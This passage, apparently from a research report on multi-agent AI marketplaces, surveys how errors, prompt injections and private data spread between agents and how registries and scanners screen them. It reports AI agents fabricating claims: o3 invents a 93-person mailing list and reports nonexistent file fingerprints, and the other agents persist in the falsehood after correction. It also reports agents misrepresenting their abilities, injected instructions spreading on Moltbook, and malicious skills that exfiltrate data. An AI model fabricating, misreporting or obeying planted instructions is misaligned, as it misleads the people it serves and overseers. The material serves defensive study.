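To measure the responses, they run the same question twice, with and without a planted error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two versions of each agent's input and output. It scores how much they differ, from 0 to 1, on four kinds of error: false facts, hallucination (invented content), unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task. For an agent *v*, the four input scores form a list **x**ᵥⁱⁿ and the four output scores a list **x**ᵥᵒᵘᵗ. REPA connects them with two equations, leaving aside the variation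 that the model cannot explain:

**x**ᵥⁱⁿ = *A*ᵥ**f**ᵥ  and  **x**ᵥᵒᵘᵗ = *M*ᵥ**x**ᵥⁱⁿ

Here **f**ᵥ lists the differences that could reach the agent, directly from the planted error or through the outputs of earlier agents. The matrix *A*ᵥ describes how those differences enter the agent's input, and *M*ᵥ how much of the input difference appears in its output. An agent that ignores a false statement has small values in *M*ᵥ, while one that repeats everything has values near 1 for the matching kinds of error. Yu and colleagues estimate both matrices by regression from the paired runs, then keep them fixed.

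In a simplified version of the conference, there is only one kind of error, and every difference in an agent's output passes unchanged into the next agent's input. A wrong date with a score of 0.6 reaches only the catering agent, which passes on half of it, so its output differs by 0.3. The supervisor passes on 80% of that, so the final plan differs by 0.24. If the same wrong date also reaches the venue and travel agents, and they respond as the catering agent does, the supervisor receives three differences of 0.3, which add up to 0.9, and the final plan differs by 0.72.

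For a larger team, REPA does the same sum over every route an error can take. A matrix *W* holds the effect of each agent's output on the next agent's output, so *W*² covers routes with two handoffs, *W*³ covers routes with three, and so on up to the longest route, *L*. The predicted difference in the final answer is

**ŷ** = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ)*MB***z**

where **z** is the planted difference, *B* describes where it enters, *M* collects the agents' responses and *C* selects the final output. The identity matrix *I* covers an error that enters at the last agent and needs no handoff. If agents work in a loop, REPA counts each turn as a separate step, which turns the loop into a longer route with an end.

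REPA's predictions rank conditions well by the size of an error's effect, but are much weaker at estimating the size itself. Yu and colleagues compared predicted and measured effects across conditions using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. REPA scored 0.83 to 0.85 on the three models, while a regression that predicted the final answer directly from the planted error, ignoring the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA's average error in predicting the size of the effect was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. An organiser could use REPA to decide which of two team designs spreads errors further, but not to estimate how much either will lose.

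To see whether this carried over to other subjects, Yu and colleagues built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions. It combines three existing question sets with seven subjects such as DNA, blockchain and the Roman Empire. For each of the ten, the team used 100 questions to fit the model, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The average error varied even more. It was 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis, although REPA ranked the conditions well in both.

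The observer's scores behind these results may have been biased because its material named the planted error, although it also included an instruction not to treat the label as evidence. In a separate check with a different scoring method, the chosen observer agreed closely with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 about false facts (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely about hallucination (0.60). Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this check does not validate the earlier scores. They tested only Qwen models in fixed arrangements, whereas a marketplace supervisor may hire a different team for every job.

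REPA can also be run backwards to find where a fault began. Yu and colleagues measured how much each agent's work had deteriorated, subtracted the part explained by earlier agents' deterioration, and selected the agent with the largest remainder as the likely source. When they disabled the first agent in a team, this method identified the source 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method based only on local changes. In a further test, they restored the selected agent's original instructions, and the team's accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, almost the 32% of an undamaged team. But the disabled agents returned a placeholder instead of an answer, and the observer checked only for missing content, counting a wrong answer as present. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can find an agent that has confidently reported the wrong price.

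REPA may be most useful for deciding which agent to give reliable information. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the one agent that REPA selected. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over a team with no documents, while the amount of text processed rose by 16%. A conference organiser might likewise benefit more from giving the hall's contract to one well-chosen agent than from sending it to all of them. To use REPA, the organiser would need about 100 paired measurements for each agent, collected without triggering real bookings.

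### When later agents improve an answer

Passing an answer from agent to agent can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects from photosynthesis to black holes. Each agent received the original question and all the previous answers, then wrote a new version. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Jamshidi and colleagues split each of the 1,250 answers into individual claims, compared them with reference facts and had a language model judge them. Scores ranged from 0, meaning no hallucination, to a maximum of 1.

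In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Jamshidi and colleagues divided the last agent's score by the first agent's to get an amplification factor, which is above 1 if the chain makes hallucination worse. The factor was 0.64 for three agents and 0.84 for two. But factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues followed claims from one answer to the next to explain how hallucination and accuracy could both fall.

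| What happened to the claim at the next agent | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The hallucination remained | 21.3% |
| The hallucination became weaker | 19.4% |
| The agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The hallucination became worse | 7.3% |
| The agent spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The agent changed the claim's meaning | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement came from agents deleting doubtful sentences, which lowers the hallucination score but may also remove useful facts. In a conference plan, for example, deleting an unconfirmed arrival time would be safe only if somebody noticed it was missing.

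The order of the models may also explain part of the improvement. In the main experiment, the first agents' average score equals GPT-5.3's average, and the third agents' equals Llama's, both to six decimal places. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have written first every time and Llama third, so the score could have fallen partly because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. The last two scores are still better than GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 as the first writer, which suggests that seeing earlier answers did help, but the choice of final model accounts for a good part of the difference.

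Jamshidi and colleagues report that a single agent with access to documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, although it hallucinated more. Its accuracy was 0.815 in one comparison and 0.798 in another, against 0.769 for the chain. If the aim is a correct answer, it may be better to spend money on looking up the facts than on two more agents to revise the answer.

These results look very different from those of Chen and colleagues, whose model never recovered from false information planted in its working notes. The tasks explain much of the difference. Every agent in *Hallucination Cascade* had the original question, which was about public knowledge that a model could have learned in training. A catering agent cannot use its training to correct a guest count of 400 when the organiser invited 40.

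Adding more agents would not necessarily drive errors to zero. Jamshidi and colleagues model the hallucination score at step *i* as *h*ᵢ = *αh*ᵢ₋₁ + *δ*, plus random variation. The factor *α* is the share of the previous error that survives, and *δ* is the new error that an unclear request introduces at each step. If *α* is between 0 and 1, a long chain settles at *δ*/(1 − *α*). With *α* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.1, it would settle at 0.2 no matter how many more agents joined. The model is theoretical, and they leave a fuller estimation of its parameters to future work, but it gives a good reason to clarify the request before adding more rounds of revision.

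### When agents agree on the wrong answer

One common defence is to give the same question to several agents and accept the majority's answer. If three agents are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on only about 0.7% of questions. If they always fail on the same questions, all three will be wrong on 5%, and the two extra agents add cost without reducing errors.

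Real models fall somewhere in between. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The significance of that figure depends on how many wrong answers were available. Two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, but almost never on a question with thousands of possible answers. The 60% also applies only to cases where both models are wrong, so it is not the probability that a particular agreement is false. Still, agreement is weaker evidence than a simple count of votes would make it appear.

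Agents can make the same error without exchanging messages. Many run on the same base model, and even models from different companies may have been trained on the same web pages and in similar ways. In another example from their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents adapted from one base model. Criminals find a way to word fraudulent transactions so that the model misclassifies them. All five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they all agree.

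Agents can also talk one another into a false consensus. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, which can lead an agent to give up a correct answer when its peers have settled on a wrong one. Each agent that gives way makes the majority look stronger to the next. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Weng and colleagues that found substantial conformity in a range of leading models. The two problems can reinforce each other. Estornell and Liu (2024), whom Reid and colleagues cite in the earlier report, found that debates between similar models can settle on the majority's view with little real argument.

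Having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers prevents the first speaker from influencing the rest. This is easy to do, but it doesn't correct a blind spot that all the agents shared from the start. Reid and colleagues also suggest adding an agent that argues against the majority, shortening the discussion so that the popular answer appears less often, and asking each agent to reconsider its position. These methods can disrupt a wrong consensus, though an agent told to disagree will sometimes argue against a correct answer.

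Using different models addresses the shared blind spots more directly. However, several models cost more to test and maintain than one, and a marketplace customer may not know which model a supplier's agent runs on. Three suppliers can sell agents under different names that are all built on the same model. Where possible, the organiser would do better to check an answer against something outside the group. For example, the hotel's contract or written confirmation is better evidence of the date than agreement among many agents.

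### The contact list that never existed

In 2025, a public experiment called the AI Village showed how a false belief can survive in a team of agents from different companies. AI Digest, part of the non-profit Sage, runs the project, in which agents work on long tasks. Each agent has its own computer and memory, and they share a group chat. In May and June, their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Four agents did most of the work: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

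According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list was real, so the file's name spread the error without any agent having to persuade another.

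All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. According to AI Digest's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there. A language model wrote the timeline's narrative, which comes with a warning of possible inaccuracies. The timeline also quotes the organiser telling the agents that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". By Reid and colleagues' count, each agent spent more than eight hours on the search.

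The agents' memories probably helped the error last. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how an agent can often catch a discrepancy within a session by checking its log of actions. After it has summarised its memory several times, only the conclusion may be left, and the next agent inherits it without the evidence. In the Village, an agent that remembered "we have a 93-person list" could no longer see that the claim had started with o3. A hostile instruction could spread through shared files and memories in the same way.

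Using models from three companies did not stop any of this. AI Digest found that o3 made things up far more often than the Claude models did, but that the other agents tended to accept its claims without question and save them as facts. The mix of models did not protect the team because they were similarly prone to believing one another. Reid and colleagues conclude that diversity can weaken a cascade without preventing it. One case cannot show whether four copies of the same model would have done worse.

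The agents also did not remember everything they were told. Gemini made real artwork for the story and emailed an image to all the others, who ignored it. AI Digest was still trying to work out why some information stays in the group's memory and some disappears. Existing tests do not settle this because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the tests measure how easily an agent adopts a wrong answer but not how firmly it resists correction afterwards.

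The agents eventually accepted that the list was imaginary, and 23 people came to the event. The Village's operator later banned o3, which had made false claims for months. A marketplace operator could also remove an agent that keeps inventing facts, but a customer could only stop hiring it. Neither step would remove the false claims from other agents' memories.

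## How hostile instructions, private data and unwanted actions spread

The imaginary mailing list in the AI Village spread because agents believed a file another agent made. An attacker can exploit the same trust through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. The text might be in a web page, an email, a shared file or another agent's reply. Trust between agents can also expose private data without an attack.

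### Why a hired agent's answer is untrusted

Well-written software keeps commands and data apart. If someone types a command into the name field of a booking form, the program stores it as a name without running it. A language model doesn't enforce this separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model processes its input as a single stream of tokens, or small pieces of text, which may mix several sources. The organiser's goal, the supervisor's notes and a hotel's web page all arrive in that stream. A developer can mark the web page as data, but the mark is just more text. Training makes the model likely to treat the page as data but doesn't guarantee it.

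The supervisor has this problem whenever a hired agent replies. The venue agent may come from an honest supplier and still copy a planted instruction from a hotel's page into its report, so keeping malicious listings out of the marketplace doesn't make the other agents' answers safe to obey. A planted instruction can also do more harm if it reaches the supervisor than if it only reaches the venue agent, because the supervisor holds the rest of the $10,000 and writes every other agent's assignment. If the supervisor obeys, it becomes a confused deputy, using its own permissions to carry out a request the hotel had no right to make.

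Teams of agents can be vulnerable to injected text even when they check one another's reasoning. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) found this in teams of medical agents that discuss a case before deciding. It also tested warnings in the prompt, injection detectors, a guardrail that removes injected text and a model trained to resist injection, but these gave only partial protection.

Changes to the system around the models can do more. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system, and four architectural defences together cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 4.2% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded. The attack success rate also doesn't measure how much legitimate work the defences block.

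### From one agent to many

An injection spreads when an agent follows it and repeats it where other agents will read it. Suppose each affected agent's output reaches ten others. If 5% of those readers follow the instruction and pass it on, each affected agent affects half an agent on average, and the spread dies out. If 20% do, each affects two more on average, and the spread grows until it runs short of new readers. Defenders can therefore limit the spread by making each agent harder to influence or by reducing the number of agents that read any one output.

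On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, each post could reach a huge audience. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes how one agent's output there becomes another's input, so a single injected instruction could spread through the whole network. Fortune (2026) also warned of attacks spreading on a mass scale.

The main measurement comes from Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), which counts 506 prompt injections aimed at agents in 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments collected over 72 hours, from 28 to 31 January 2026. If each injection was in a separate post or comment, about 2% of the material contained one. One actor was responsible for 61% of the injection attempts that involved APIs (the interfaces programs use to send each other requests) and for 86% of the manipulative content.

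Simula Research Laboratory concludes that manipulation between agents is "both effective and scalable". The count of 506 attempts is better evidence that manipulation is scalable than that it is effective, because it shows that one actor can make many attempts. The number of agents they compromised is unknown. To show that the attempts worked, researchers would need records of what agents did after reading them, such as revealing a password or repeating the instruction. The platform's total of 1.5 million registered accounts also doesn't show how many independent agents were exposed, since one operator can cheaply run many agents.

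In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used an unsanctioned message board while attacking the AI company Hugging Face, according to an August investigation by the evaluation organisation METR. The incident is evidence that unwanted behaviour can spread through a shared channel.

### How private data reaches the wrong party

Reid and colleagues call it context leakage when data that a system handles for one principal appears in another principal's context. They trace it partly to training, which mostly prepares models to talk with one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found that the chat interfaces they tested also assumed a single user. The interfaces had only one "user" role, so messages from several people had to share it, each labelled with a name. The model then has to work out from the text who is allowed to know what.

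*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the source of a widely cited leakage rate of roughly 40%. The researchers wrote 20 meeting transcripts with GPT-4's help. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party or a health problem, and also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting. The model was told to summarize the meeting for all the attendees and to respect privacy.

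The June 2023 version of GPT-4 leaked the secret in 39% of its meeting summaries, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. Over ten runs, GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80% of the meetings. InstructGPT, an older model, leaked it in only 9% of summaries but left out the public information in 64%. These are old models, and each worked alone, so these rates are not estimates of leakage between today's marketplace agents.

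Newer models do better, though some protect secrets by being unhelpful. Yang and colleagues had 26 models guard confidential records while simulated users, some of them falsely claiming authority, asked for access. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but 60.4 for serving people who were entitled to an answer. On the same two measures, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 98.1 and 92.9. Privacy also declined as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a one-question test would have missed most of its leaks.

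Bargaining creates a subtler leak. The venue agent might never state its budget, but a hotel can infer it if the agent rejects every offer above $4,000. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of privacy in negotiations between agents, found considerable leakage of a similar kind, in which agents hint at a secret or reveal part of it. Reid and colleagues point out that such clues accumulate over many messages, and that filtering individual messages is only a partial solution.

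### Separate contexts and placeholders

Context isolation gives each principal and each task its own context, with no shared conversation or memory, so an agent can't reveal information it never received. If a supplier's venue agent works for two organisers who want the same hall, the supplier runs a separate copy for each. Isolation can also separate counterparties, so that one hotel's confidential offer never enters the conversation with another. However, agents lose useful connections, such as the chance to negotiate a joint discount, and whatever combines their results still has access to everything.

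Isolation is harder when public and private facts arrive in the same document, because something has to sort them. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such sorting on the same meeting-summary test. One agent extracted the events, another decided which were private, and a third wrote the summary.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o leaked the secret | GPT-4o omitted the public fact | Llama 3.1 70B leaked the secret | Llama 3.1 70B omitted the public fact |
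|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| One agent, told to work in steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| Three agents, writer gets public items and the transcript | 15.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| Three agents, writer gets only public items | 15.0% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 26.0% |

In the last arrangement, the writer never saw the transcript, yet GPT-4o's team still leaked 15% of the time, so the earlier agents must have passed the secret on as public. That figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the improvement over one agent is uncertain. GPT-4o balanced leaks and omissions best when the writer received every item, with the private ones labelled, but no transcript. Its leak rate was then 8.5% and its omission rate 10.0%. Isolation is more dependable when software can sort the data by a known fact, such as which customer owns a record, than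 when a model has to judge what is sensitive.

Even when agents are perfectly isolated from one another, someone can combine their answers to infer private facts. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) built cases in which no single agent could reveal a private fact but several harmless answers together did. For instance, a hotel might learn from the travel agent that a speaker arrives a day early and from the catering agent that she can't eat before noon that day, and guess that she has a medical appointment. Agents that consulted one another before answering limited such leaks while losing fewer useful answers than agents that each tried to anticipate the attacker alone.

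Placeholders protect values that an agent has to pass on but doesn't need to read. In the scheme that Reid and colleagues describe, the travel agent would handle a label such as "passport 3". Trusted software would check that the airline may receive the number, then insert it into the booking. The agent couldn't leak the number because it would never receive it. Placeholders don't suit information that an agent has to reason about, such as the dietary requirements a catering agent needs to plan a menu.

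Removing private words after an agent has read them is a weaker protection. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) deleted a list of sensitive phrases from agents' material. None of the phrases appeared in the 288 outputs from each of two models, and the agents still did nearly all their tasks. But two outside reviewers both found a leak in 10 of 130 sampled outputs, where the wording still revealed what kind of secret had been removed.

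### Tags that travel with the data

Private information often comes with a limit on its use, such as "for the caterer only". Agents tend to drop the limit when they pass the information on, and the next agent then can't tell that one existed. Wang and colleagues wrote 36 scenarios in areas such as scheduling and medical administration, then scored how well summaries preserved facts and limits, from 0 for lost to 1 for intact. When GPT-5-mini had 25 words for the summary, facts scored 0.997 and limits 0.690. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the scores were 0.972 and 0.580.

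The wording of a limit also affects disclosure. When GPT-5-mini received a secret with no limit attached, it disclosed the secret in 44 of 48 outputs. The count fell to 35 when "use discretion" was added, to 6 with a polite request not to disclose the secret, and to 2 with a direct order. These counts cover exact phrases and listed alternatives, and a broader count that included paraphrases showed the same pattern.

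A tag in a fixed field can replace a prose statement of who may see a fact. Wang and colleagues tagged each fact with a list of permitted audiences from their answer key, then introduced errors into the lists. The table compares these tags with only instructing agents to preserve the limits, which they tested on a larger set of prompts.

| Protection | GPT-5-mini leaks | GPT-5-mini task success | DeepSeek-R1-32B leaks | DeepSeek-R1-32B task success |
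|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to preserve limits | 20% | 99.7% | 15% | 98.6% |
| Correct audience tags | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Tags with 10% errors | 8% | 94.8% | 8% | 97.9% |
| Tags with 30% errors | 23% | 90.6% | 31% | 86.5% |

The perfect scores are an upper bound, because the researchers already knew the correct audiences. A real marketplace would need people or software to write the tags, and at a 30% error rate the tags leaked more than the instruction did. The scenarios also had no attacker, so they only provide evidence about accidental leaks.

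Tags can record where data came from as well as who may see it. Reid and colleagues suggest that an origin tag on the AI Village's empty file would have distinguished it from a real mailing list. Such tagging is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels every piece of data and checks the label before an agent sends the data or acts on it.

The difficulty is deciding what label a model's output should have. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the default rule. If an output *y* draws on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its label is

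*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*₁) ⊔ *L*(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*x*ₙ)

where ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that still respects all the inputs' restrictions. For example, the guest list might be trusted and restricted to the organiser and caterer, while a hotel's web page is untrusted and open to anyone. A summary of both is then untrusted and restricted to the organiser and caterer, even if it mentions no guest.

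Restrictions accumulate quickly under this rule. After the supervisor has read the guest list, the passports and three hotel pages, its software may block it from sending anyone anything, even the date. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. A looser rule that tracks only copied words would miss other routes. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracking must also cover paraphrases, influence on an agent's decisions, and information that returns from memory in a later session. In a test with 400 scenarios, their tool detected such flows better than an existing label-based system, but it works offline, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for stopping a payment.

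### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Label explosion is less of a problem if the planner, the agent that makes decisions, never reads untrusted text. A separate model with no tools can read the hotel's page and extract the price, which the planner then uses without seeing the page. A planted instruction can still make that model report a false price, but the model has no way to spend money.

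CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this reader with a fixed plan and origin tags. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the plan. For the conference, the plan might be to collect three quotes, choose the cheapest hall for forty people and pay its deposit. A reading model without tools extracts the details from the hotels' replies. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the rules before running it. If text in a hotel's reply would redirect the deposit to another account, the interpreter can block the payment because the account number came from an untrusted source.

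*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents with tools, while task performance stayed comparable. A later comparison in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) suggests that CaMeL can reduce task performance substantially. A rival design, ELBA, completed about 15% more tasks than CaMeL without security rules, and roughly twice as many with them. ELBA lets the reading agent use tools, but restricts those tools once the agent has read untrusted data. The wider gap with security rules suggests that much of CaMeL's loss came from enforcing them.

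A fixed plan also requires knowing the form of every answer in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, found that the system needed full descriptions of what each tool returns to perform tasks reasonably well. CaMeL's planner must write the code to process a reply before the reply arrives, so it can't look at an unfamiliar reply and adapt as an ordinary agent can. A single organisation can write these descriptions once with modest effort, but in a marketplace each supplier would have to publish its agent's output format and keep to it.

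*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared different agent structures and found that confining sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the useful work lost to information-flow rules. The conference organiser could give the payment tool to one agent that never reads hotel pages, leaving the venue agent free to browse. The analysis used no language model, so it shows how the rules restrict a design but not how well real agents would work within it. None of these rules would detect a false price in a permitted field, which requires checking the price itself.

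## Deciding which agents may enter and which to trust

Information-flow rules limit the harm a dishonest agent can do once it has joined a job, but a marketplace operator can also try to keep that agent out. Suppose a small firm has built a new catering agent and wants to list it on the marketplace where the conference organiser hires agents. The operator needs to find out who the firm is, what the agent does, what access it needs, and whether it works properly with other suppliers' agents. After listing the agent, the operator has to handle updates and complaints, and may have to remove it.

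### Who stands behind the agent

The firm's internet domain is a convenient place to start. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the firm first creates two matching keys, then keeps the private key secret and sends the public key with its application. The registry, which records admitted agents, then checks that the firm controls the domain it names. Typically, the firm has to add a particular value to the domain's public records, which only someone in control of the domain can do.

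If the check succeeds, the registry links the domain, the public key and the agent's version, issues certificates, and records the registration in a log that others can inspect. Anyone who later contacts the agent can verify that it holds the private key, so another program can't easily impersonate it.

This proves that the applicant controls a domain and a key, but not that it is a real catering business, since anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars. An operator could also ask for company registration documents, a bank account and a named person who is responsible for the agent. Those checks cost more and slow entry, but they make it harder for a banned supplier to return under a new name.

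### What an Agent Card proves

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for communication between agents. An agent that uses it publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent to other software. The catering agent's card would give its name, the address for requests, the login method and a description of its abilities, such as "orders catering for up to 200 guests". The supplier writes the description. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A defines how agents communicate but leaves the applications that use it to decide whether to trust them.

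A supplier can sign the card with its private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. This prevents an attacker from intercepting orders by altering the address on the card. However, a supplier can also sign a false claim. If the agent fails with more than 50 guests, the signature on "up to 200 guests" is still valid. The signature also doesn't cover the software running at the address, so the supplier could switch to a cheaper model without changing the card.

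*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on how well such descriptions help a buyer find the right agent. The researchers ran eight agents with overlapping abilities and wrote 24 requests, each with one agent designated as the best match. A search of the Agent Cards by keywords and meaning ranked that agent first for 83% of the requests. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, the share fell to 74%, and the average time rose from about half a second to 101 seconds.

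The difference is only about two requests, so it is weak evidence that interviews make selection worse. But Pautsch and colleagues also observed agents misrepresenting their abilities in ways that could help them get selected. An interview mostly collects more claims from the agent unless the agent has to do work whose result the operator can check.

### Screening for malicious entries

Most of the evidence about malicious listings comes from stores of skills. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, describes a skill as a small package containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. ClawHub is the public skill store for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer and can run commands, change files and send data over the internet. Evidence from ClawHub is also relevant to agent marketplaces because a malicious skill can turn an honest agent into a confused deputy.

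In January 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub. An audit by the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that stole data from Macs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities, so it could not tell those accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

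*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) and *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) each later reported a larger count.

| Source of the count | Skills examined | Malicious skills | How they detected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | An audit with help from an OpenClaw agent |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | ClawHub's automated verdicts, which draw on three scanners |
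| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 (0.9%) | Analysis of instructions and code, followed by test runs and a manual audit |

The lower percentages in the later counts don't show that ClawHub became safer, because the counts used different methods and a few attackers could upload hundreds of skills at once. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns. A scanner that catches all of them might therefore miss a different kind of attack.

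The operator responded first by letting users report skills and then by scanning skills. *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* (Verma, 2026) covered OpenClaw's announcement on 9 February that VirusTotal would check every new skill. VirusTotal looks for known malware, and a language model summarises what the skill's instructions and code do. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw warns that an attack written in ordinary language may get through because it contains no known malware.

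By the end of May, ClawHub was using three kinds of scanner. VirusTotal combines about seventy antivirus engines, a second tool searches code and text for dangerous patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the access it requests. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that 82% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one of the three scanners. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged 14. But SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the 25,504 skills with a suspicious verdict, many of which were risky because of the access they requested.

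An operator that relied on one scanner would therefore miss much of what the others find. These figures don't show how accurate each scanner is, because the final verdict came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. With warnings on 38% of the store's skills, the warnings give a buyer little help in choosing one.

A scanner can detect some attacks only by analyzing a skill's instructions and code together. Zhao and colleagues found a skill for editing PowerPoint files that included an instruction to run a "backup" script after each edit. The instruction looked routine, but the script sent the presentation to an outside server. Their scanner translates instructions into simple program steps, connects those steps to the bundled code and tracks where sensitive data goes. In a test on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, it found 95% of the malicious ones, and 80% of the skills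 it flagged were malicious.

These results imply that the scanner wrongly flagged about 24% of the benign skills. In a store with 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the same rates would produce about 95 correct flags and 2,400 false ones. So even a good scanner may leave the operator with a lot of checking. Zhao and colleagues used test runs and manual audits before confirming their 627 cases.

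Scanning did not stop the attacks. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further malicious skills on 25 June, including two that stole data from Macs. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm AIR claimed that a harmless fake skill it had made passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reached 26,000 agents.

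### Testing the agent with others

A clean scan is not evidence that an agent does its job well. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which studied skills for software engineering, found that ClawHub's checks mainly cover the preconditions for safe reuse and don't directly test whether a skill works in a new setting. Testing the catering agent alone would reveal more, but it would still miss failures between agents, such as the clash with the hall's catering rule.

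Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, in which the harm an agent could do increases gradually as evidence about it accumulates. They wrote for organisations that control all their agents, but an operator could make similar stages a condition of listing. For the catering agent, they might look like this:

1. The agent orders from simulated caterers, and no money moves.
2. It plans simulated events with venue and travel agents from other suppliers.
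3. It prepares orders for real events, and a person checks and places each one.
4. It places real orders worth up to $200.
5. It receives a full listing, with continued monitoring.

The operator would move the agent to the next stage only when it met a standard set in advance, and would move it back a stage after a serious incident or a major update. The early stages carry little risk, while the later ones provide better evidence but allow some real mistakes.

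In the first two stages, the operator can also introduce faults, as Chen and colleagues did with their chains of calculations. It could make the caterer's order form fail, have the venue agent and the supervisor give different dates, plant an instruction in a menu, or put the hall's catering rule in a footnote. The operator has to score stopping to ask a question as a success when that is a good response, because a test that rewards only completed orders would favour agents that guess.

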